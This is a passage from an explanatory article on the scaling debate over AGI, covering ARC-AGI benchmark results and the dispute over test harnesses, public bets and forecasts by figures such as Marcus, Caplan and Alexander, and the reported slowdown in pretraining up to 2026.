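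Scores roughly doubled again by the middle of 2026. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 92.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, for less than three dollars a puzzle on each. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results of the last ARC-AGI-2 contest, which the foundation released on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85 percent threshold for the grand prize, and Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent. Chen's program ran offline on hidden puzzles, as EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports.

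The foundation suspects that training on ARC material explains part of the leading models' progress. While testing Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, its staff noticed that the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". Those are the correct ARC colours for these digits, but the prompt contained only digits and did not mention ARC. The model's training data must have included a good deal of ARC material.

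That alone doesn't show that Google trained the model to solve the puzzles, because people have discussed them online for years, and the foundation says the exposure may have been incidental. But the foundation also describes how a company could go further, by having a model invent new puzzles, solve them, check its solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few test puzzles would be very different from one the model had practised, so even a score on entirely new puzzles would still be the kind that Chollet said developers can buy.

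The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* takes a similar view of ARC-AGI-1. One of its examples is Poetiq, a company whose software has commercial models write code for each puzzle, run it and correct the errors.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Players get no explanation of what the controls do or what counts as winning. A model's prompt states only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit its moves. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Later levels require players to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

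ARC Prize published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and kept 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for its contest. It made the hidden games harder and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public ones would help less.

A player's score depends on how many actions each completed level took:

level score = (baseline human's actions ÷ player's actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1 percent for the level. The score for a level cannot go much above 100 percent. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the total and the fifth a third. Only moves in the game count as actions, however long the model reasons between them.

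To set the baseline, the foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each and without instruction. At first the baseline for a level was the second-best player's result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded lucky early choices, so the foundation changed it to the median result among players who completed the level.

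ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that at least two people finished each game. In the foundation's data for the public games, players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only two of fourteen finished another.

The AI figure also needs interpretation because the formula makes weak play look even weaker. At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok 4.20 0.1. Those models were plainly bad at the games, but even a model that completed every level with three times the baseline number of actions would get only 11 percent. One that played the first of five levels perfectly and then got stuck would get less than 7. Like the all-or-nothing scoring of GPT-3's arithmetic, the formula can make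 fairly steady improvement look sudden.

### How GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 failed

About a month after ARC-AGI-3 launched, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on it and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. ARC Prize Foundation staff reviewed 160 recordings of the two models' games. Coding agents did a first pass, and people checked the findings. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common kinds of failure.

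The most common failure was to identify what a control did without working out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 found within six moves that one key rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but it never combined them to reproduce the target picture and scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Sokoban, and then used their moves to test rules from those games. GPT-5.5 mistook a key-matching game for Breakout. This closely resembles Chollet's complaint that language models retrieve something familiar when they need to work out something new.

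In other cases a model won a level without working out its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while acting on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, which was harmless in that level. It kept acting on that assumption in the second level, which required pushing objects into matching shapes, and never recovered.

Opus settled on a theory quickly and kept it when it was wrong, whereas GPT-5.5 often described the right idea among several others but didn't act on it. In the terms of the wider dispute, neither built a reliable world model of the game. The sample covers only two models and the public games, and the foundation could see GPT-5.5's reasoning only by running it in a special mode.

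### The dispute over harnesses

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, then the highest verified result. OpenAI thought this was oddly low for a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved open problems in mathematics. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attributed much of the low score to the foundation's harness.

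That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness kept the model's past moves and the short notes written beside them, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, replaced a long history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the same scale.

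The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares OpenAI's new score of 38.3 percent with 30.2 percent for Claude Opus 5. The comparison probably favors OpenAI's model, because its score comes from the easier public games, while Opus 5's seems to come from the hidden ones. The Decoder writes that Opus 5 had quadrupled the record, and 30.2 percent is about four times the 7.8 percent that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the hidden games.

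Before launch, researchers at Duke University built a more elaborate harness than ARC Prize's while looking at three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game they hadn't seen and left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that people can put a lot of their own intelligence into a harness without making the model any better at new tasks, so it kept its own harness plain.

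*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went furthest in this direction. In their harness, a model writes the rules of each game as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. They report 99 percent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. When the first model scored below 80 on a game, they ran the second and kept the better result, which raises the average somewhat.

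Chollet replied to OpenAI that harnesses made for the benchmark, or containing knowledge of its format, were still banned. He allowed general settings that any customer could switch on, provided that companies reported the settings and the cost. Where it can, the foundation has since published two scores for a model, one with its standard harness and one with what it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses the company's own memory features.

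The Provider Adapter seems better for comparing models with people, because human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

### GPT-6 Astra

In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the hidden games with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter. Later models repeated the pattern:

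| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, by December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, by December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by December | 81.2% | not reported |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks down the results by how much reasoning the testers allowed. Scores ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent with the standard harness, but stayed between 96.7 and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter, even when the testers set the reasoning effort to "none". A continuous record of the game apparently raised Astra's scores much more than long reasoning before each move.

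Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation admits that it was wrong to expect action efficiency to keep separating people from AI. It thought even a model that could finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. That was true of programs that search by brute force, but the leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, played about as efficiently as people.

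The AI systems cost much more than the human testers, though. Astra's 99.9 percent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

Astra's notes were unusually compact. It tracked a game in a shorthand it invented, with entries such as "retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" for a planned sequence of moves. ARC Prize describes this as turning an unfamiliar game into a small symbolic world model. In a separate trial where Astra could run code, it wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others to handle combat and predict patrols, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

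### Small solvers

A few researchers have attacked the grid puzzles from the other end, with programs that are tiny by the standards of language models and do nothing else:

| Solver | How it works | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7-million-parameter network that repeatedly revises its answer | about 45% | about 8% |
| CompressARC | Network trained on one puzzle at a time, with no pretraining | 20–34% | about 4% |
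| Mithil Vakde's solver | Small Transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half | 44% | 7% |
| AlexNot | Search for short programs, with no neural network | not reported | 13% |
| Unnamed contest entry | 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch | not reported | 36% |

The first two won awards in the foundation's 2025 paper contest, and ARC Prize reports their scores. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a run that cost 67 cents on one graphics card. The teams used different sets of puzzles, some public and some hidden, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

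GPT-3 had 25,000 times as many parameters as the Tiny Recursive Model but scored zero. Size is therefore neither sufficient to solve these puzzles nor necessary for a respectable score, which is encouraging for people who want new ideas. Case and Danger report in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that AlexNot costs a few thousandths of a cent per puzzle, and that combining it with the neural network that won the 2025 contest worked better than using either alone.

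But nobody would call these programs generally intelligent. They can't hold a conversation or play one of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Their authors designed them for the ARC format, and Vakde's solver trains on about a thousand ARC puzzles before it answers. If a network this limited can score 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1, then that score is weak evidence of general intelligence in any system.

The games have been harder for small solvers, but not out of reach. In a trial contest in the summer of 2025, a small network that learned which actions changed the screen won with a score of 12.6 percent on three hidden games. The following spring, frontier models still scored below 1 percent on the full test. According to Faisal, the leading contest entry on ARC-AGI-3, from the team Tufa Labs, had reached 72.6 percent by December 2026 with open-source software that runs offline.

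### Did scaling win?

The ARC-AGI-1 results count against the narrow reading of the scaling hypothesis, that scaling up models and text is enough. Four years of larger models and more text raised the score from 0 to 5 percent, and the later gains came after developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

The broad reading did much better, because it includes those additions among the things to scale. Astra is another reasoning model. The Provider Adapter changes only the harness, so the result still counts as evidence for scaling. The harness also cannot explain the whole rise, because the best OpenAI score went from 7.8 percent in July to 62.7 percent in September with ARC Prize's own harness both times.

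The cause of that rise is hard to know from outside OpenAI. The company has disclosed that it trains its models to reason privately before each reply or use of a tool, keeping earlier reasoning in the conversation and replacing history that grows too long with summaries. The Provider Adapter is therefore close to the conditions the models trained in. Neither OpenAI's July article nor ARC Prize's account of Astra covers what the models practised on, how much compute each stage of training used, or whether the practice included games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI did train on thousands of similar games, the 99.9 percent score partly reflects that practice, though the hidden games were meant to make it difficult to raise scores this way.

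Supporters of neurosymbolic systems can point to Astra's shorthand and the programs it wrote. The shorthand is weak evidence, since nobody built a symbolic component into the model. A neural network produced the symbols as text, and no rule-following program had to process them. The harness that Zeng and colleagues built is fully neurosymbolic, and it reached 99 percent on the public games about two months before Astra did as well on harder games without it. Sutton's essay describes the same order of events in chess and speech recognition. However, the foundation cannot see what happens behind a company's interface, and its paper notes that models might be using tools there.

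Chollet predicted that pretraining would not produce the ability to adapt to new tasks, and on that point he was arguably right. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, calls test-time reasoning the key innovation. It also says that today's reasoning models do well only where they have broad knowledge of a field and an exact way to check answers, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" are still a long way off. Five months after that paper, Astra was learning unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. This result doesn't test the claim about innovation, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end.

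Chollet reviewed the foundation's article on Astra before publication. The article calls the model a step change and real progress towards generalisation, and adds, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched the games, the foundation had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It is now preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent ideas rather than apply known ones.

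Supporters of scaling may feel that they can't win, since a low score counts against them and a high one leads to another test. They have a point, although the foundation openly defines its target as whatever gap remains between AI and people. The gaps have also been closing faster. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 well over one, and ARC-AGI-3 six months.

Whether Astra meets the 2019 definition is harder to settle. ARC-AGI-3 counts only a player's moves within a game, and by that measure Astra learns more efficiently than most people. Chollet's definition also accounts for what a system started with, and Astra started with more text and practice than a person could get through in many lifetimes. People start with a brain shaped by evolution and some decades of handling objects, and there is no accepted way to compare the two starting points.

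## Bets and dated predictions by both sides

The ARC-AGI puzzles grew out of a theory of intelligence. Other people in the dispute predicted specific results, often by a given date, and some bet money on them. Their predictions are easier to score, but most specify only what an AI system will do, while the dispute over scaling is about how it will become able to do it. A critic can therefore lose a bet because of a system that uses a new method, even if the result doesn't show that scaling was the cause.

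### Marcus's wall and LeCun's table

In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022), Gary Marcus wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". He pointed to results from DeepMind and Google in which larger models gained little in truthfulness, reasoning or common sense. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbol-manipulating programs, and one of his examples was a 2021 contest in NetHack, a game that generates a new dungeon each time, where a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

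Marcus's essay gave no deadline or test for its claims. Its claim about common sense looked wrong within a year, when GPT-4 nearly matched people on HellaSwag. Its claim about truthfulness held up better, since GPT-4 still made things up and got most of its improvement on TruthfulQA from training after pretraining. The ARC-AGI-1 results partly support Marcus's claim about reasoning, because scores stayed near zero until developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning.

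Marcus has since explained the wall in more than one way. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, he said he meant mainly compositionality, the ability to build and understand a whole from its parts. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) presented the essay as an early warning that "pure scaling" of data and computing would not produce AGI, and he told Communications of the ACM much the same. This later version is right so far on the narrow reading, but it is a safer claim than the one Sam Altman and Yann LeCun had mocked, that returns were already diminishing.

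LeCun had made a sharper claim that January on Lex Fridman's podcast. He said that a model trained on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object standing on it, because this is so obvious that no text explains it. Within about a year, users were posting examples of ChatGPT answering this correctly.

That counts against the claim as LeCun put it, and in favour of the view that text teaches much about the physical world. A defender could reply that the podcast itself had put the example into text. A model might also describe a moving table correctly and still be unable to predict from a video where a cup will end up. The table was a poor test because that kind of prediction matters more to LeCun's case for world models, and no written answer could show whether a model can do it.

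### Caplan's exams

The economist Bryan Caplan doubted AI on more general grounds. ChatGPT had got a D on his labour economics midterm, and he believed that at least 95 percent of new technologies promise far more than they deliver. In January 2023 he made a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, on terms set out by Caplan in *AI Bet!*:

- By 30 January 2029, an AI of Barnett's choice takes Caplan's six most recent midterms, once each.
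- Caplan grades them as he would a student's, and another economist hears any appeals.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five. Otherwise Caplan wins $500.

According to Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won all 24 of his previous bets.

Three months later, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the same midterm. The cutoff for an A was 60, and only three students had done better. GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what an author had argued. It got 3 out of 10 on a question about whether licensing raises mechanics' wages, which requires only basic supply and demand to answer.

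Caplan suspected that his blog post had leaked into the training data, so he tried an exam from a new course. He wrote in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 got the top score in the class. He admitted that relying on base rates had failed, but he did not concede the bet, which has two years left to run, because he still saw a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

Caplan's bet favours the narrow reading more than any of the others. GPT-4 answered without tools or long reasoning, and OpenAI's own comparison suggests that nearly all of its exam ability came from pretraining. But Caplan based his bet on how new technologies usually turn out, so his likely defeat is little evidence about whether neural networks lack something specific.

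### Alexander's image wager

In June 2022, image generators could not reliably follow prompts that specified how several objects related to each other. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander expected slightly better language models to fix most of these errors. Vitor, a commenter, replied that the errors came from the lack of an "actual internal world model", and the two bet $100.

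*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Alexander, 2025) gives the terms of Alexander's bet on AI image generation. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would get five prompts, including "a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail", and produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one image was correct in every detail. Gwern Branwen would settle disagreements.

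| Date | Model | Prompts correct | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 | Staff of the data company Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Gwern |

Alexander counted three correct prompts in the September 2022 images and announced his victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, then withdrew the claim. That December, Metaculus opened the question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022). Its forecasters put the chance at 90 percent, but they were wrong. Counting correct images also took judgement. A LessWrong reader credited Imagen 3 with four correct prompts in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, while Alexander credited it with three.

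Gary Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but disputed what the win meant. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, he pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on similar ones. He then asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. It failed four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure, using a long prompt about a fox, a newspaper and a raven. He compared that failure to a person's difficulty remembering instructions heard only once.

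Marcus made a new prediction that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027 because of limits inherent in language models. He didn't specify how long a search could take and still count as easy.

Surge AI had described the wager as a test of whether "bigger (but not fundamentally different) models" would fix the errors. The winning model, GPT-4o, was fairly different from DALL-E 2. It generates images piece by piece within the language model itself, whereas DALL-E 2 used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The result therefore doesn't show that enlarging DALL-E 2 would have been enough. It is still evidence against Vitor's view, because he had expected language models to have the same fault, and the fix came from joining image generation more closely to a language model.

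### Marcus's lists of tasks

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI*, offered him a $100,000 bet on five things AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on;
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen;
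- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language;
- convert arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Others raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk had not replied.

In 2024, Musk made another prediction, that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI by the end of 2025* that the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise Marcus's bet against this to $10 million. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus had also listed ordinary activities that he seriously doubted AI would manage by then, including learning almost any new video game within hours. He was right about video games at the deadline, since leading models still scored below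 1 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on them.

Marcus made his most detailed bet in December 2024, with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The terms, which they published in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, require AI to be able to do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. A panel of judges decides, and a task counts if it is feasible with about a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody has built the system. The system can be tailored somewhat to the tasks, but using a separate system for each task is not allowed.

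Brundage pays $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus pays $2,000 if Brundage wins, so the odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 percent chance.

The judges haven't ruled on anything yet, so the last column below is a rough estimate. The evidence is best for games and mathematics.

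| Task | Evidence, or what the judges would need | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow a new film, including plot twists and jokes | A trial on a film with no reviews available | Likely |
| 2. Answer questions about a new novel | A trial on an unpublished novel | Likely |
| 3. Write obituaries of New York Times quality, with no obvious inventions | A check of each claim against sources | Likely |
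| 4. Learn almost any new video game within hours | Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results, though those games need no quick reactions | Largely met |
| 5. Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | A lawyer's judgement, and a search for each cited case | Likely |
| 6. Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | A standard for "bug-free", which few human programs of that length would meet | Open |
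| 7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Literary judgement | Doubtful |
| 8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Literary judgement | Doubtful |
| 9. Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human involvement | The mathematical results of 2026 | Disputed |
| 10. Convert proofs into checkable form | Success on 20 papers out of 20 | Likely |

Even if AI succeeds at tasks 1 to 6 and task 10, that makes only seven, so Brundage also needs at least one of the books, the screenplays or the discoveries. A reader commented under the bet that these three tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI, and that Marcus had probably got favorable terms.

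Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Metaculus forecasters expect Marcus to lose on his five 2022 tasks, giving AI a 96 percent chance of managing more than two of them before 2030. But they favoured him in the Brundage bet, which includes four of those tasks, adds several harder ones and requires AI to manage eight of ten.

The best candidate for a discovery is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge produced the proof with Claude in November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released it as 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that only a week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around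 2035.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that the AI could not have done it alone. Alpöge had guided it for months. If the judges agree with him, the proof fails the condition about human involvement. They would also have to decide whether a mathematical proof counts as a scientific discovery. The proof is good evidence that task 10 is within reach, since AI can clearly write formal mathematics at great length. But Alpöge didn't start from a paper in English, so the proof isn't an example of the task.

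### Dates from supporters of scaling

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He extrapolated from larger computers and more efficient algorithms, then added "unhobbling", his term for giving models such things as tools and time to reason. His forecast is close to the broad reading and more specific about its causes than most. It still has a year to run, and "strikingly plausible" can't be scored as a probability. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger, tracks 22 of his wider predictions individually.

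Dario Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he wrote that it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems, able to match Nobel laureates in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of forecasts on LessWrong, lists other criteria, such as using any interface available to a person doing digital work and reasoning alone through tasks that take hours, days or weeks.

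As of December 2026, the period the company predicted has not ended. AI has arguably reached that standard in mathematics, but saying it has done so in most disciplines would be a much larger claim. In January 2026, Amodei himself allowed up to two more years.

Amodei set a firmer deadline in March 2025, when he said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed, along with Musk's forecast for 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would surpass radiologists within five years. Of the five forecasts it had settled by September 2026, the only one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

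Predictions about GPT-5 failed more plainly. In March 2023 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen wrote that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve AGI. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. It scored 57 percent under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and Altman said that it lacked the ability to keep learning after release. However, GPT-5 combined a fast model with a reasoning model and software that chose between them, so its release did not test whether simply making GPT-4 larger would produce AGI.

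### Disputes over the terms

Many of these predictions are too vague to be proven wrong. "Could arrive as early as 2026" is compatible with any date from 2026 onwards. The journalist Kevin Roose predicted in 2025 that one or more companies would soon claim to have created AGI, which could come true if a company changed its marketing. A precise year can also mislead. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years, and many readers took 2027 to be the date the group expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later.

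People also revise terms after publishing them, sometimes for good reasons. In June 2024 Marcus added to his 2022 list that a single system had to do the tasks, since three separate programs would not show generality. That made the bet harder to win, though it fits the definition of AGI he had given at the start. The mathematics task in the Brundage bet was made easier. After the mathematician Daniel Litt objected to the original wording, the parties limited it to papers that rely mainly on mathematics already in formal libraries. Litt also conceded his own 2025 bet that AI would not soon write a paper worthy of a leading journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills – and then suddenly changed his mind*.

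The hardest disputes arise when a system succeeds by a method that neither side had named. Marcus credits much of the Riemann proof to Lean, a symbolic system, and to mathlib, its human-written library of more than two million lines. He had called for combining neural and symbolic methods in this way in the Nautilus essay. A supporter of scaling would answer that the neural network wrote the proof and used Lean as a tool, much as a mathematician uses a computer. Both descriptions are accurate, and the bet's outcome doesn't favor either one because it depends only on whether AI can do the task.

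A bet on scaling would have to specify in advance how the model is built. To test the narrow reading of "scaling alone," the parties could require a model that was only pretrained on text, without tools or reinforcement learning, and test it on questions written after its training ended. Companies now have little reason to sell such a model, so this bet would be difficult to run.

### What forecasters expected

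Predictions about numerical benchmark scores avoid most arguments about wording. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned a forecasting contest on four benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50 percent by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50.3 percent just before the first deadline, about three years earlier than they had forecast.

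Forecasters underestimated progress on MMLU as well as MATH, but overestimated progress on making image recognition resistant to deliberate tampering. Language models' achievements in 2022 and 2023 surprised most experts, according to an article from Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI.

Minerva is informative about scaling because Google reported the effect of each step. PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter model it started from, scored 8.8 percent. Further training on scientific papers and mathematical web pages raised that to 33.6 percent, and having the model answer each problem many times and taking the most common answer raised it to 50.3 percent. An 8-billion-parameter Minerva scored 14.1 percent, higher than the full-sized PaLM. Size still helped among the Minerva models, but most of the unexpected gain came from better-chosen training text and more inference compute. That favours the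 broad reading of scaling over one that counts only larger models.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in one survey were mostly close to the actual results. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of computer security skills, where the median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent.

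Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by different groups. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen months.

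| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
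| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he set many of his forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also thought of scores as rising by a fixed number of points, but low scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2 to 4 percent is comparable to one from 10 to 20, not 10 to 12.

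The forecasters were too cautious about some things, but Todd agrees that most were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. His own prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. AI Forecast Ledger's much harsher scores are compatible with his conclusion because it selects the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the most extreme.

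None of these forecasts specified how AI would reach the score. Todd had published a forecast in March 2025 that did, and it is the closest thing to a dated prediction of the broad reading. He wrote that pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and better software for agents would all keep producing gains through 2028. In October 2026 he judged that all four were still doing so.

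## The reported slowdown in pretraining, 2024 to 2026

When Todd predicted in March 2025 that pretraining would keep producing gains, many people thought the gains had nearly stopped. The doubts had started the previous November, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Both outlets relied on unnamed sources, and none of the companies published measurements that could have confirmed or refuted the reports.

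In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever told the NeurIPS conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". He attributed this to a shortage of data and did not say that the scaling law had failed. Computing power keeps growing, he said, but there is only one internet, and he compared its text to a fossil fuel. He named AI agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors.

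### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In its launch article, OpenAI presented the model as an example of scaling "unsupervised learning", its term for pretraining, as distinct from scaling reasoning. The company gave no compute figure. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had tried the model early, put its pretraining compute at about ten times GPT-4's. He found it slightly better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to.

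Sam Altman had warned that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks", according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. Glenn Lockwood's notes *GPT 4.5* list its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times the prices he gives for GPT-4o. Lockwood called the model "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". OpenAI withdrew it from its API that July.

GPT-5 followed in August. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models", but many users were underwhelmed. The research group Epoch AI estimated that September that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. The name had suggested otherwise, because each earlier whole-number version had taken very roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. OpenAI was getting more improvement per dollar from reinforcement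 learning on a smaller model, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to be larger again. If that estimate is right, GPT-5 is weak evidence of what a much bigger pretraining run would have done, because OpenAI did not attempt one.

### The critics' reading

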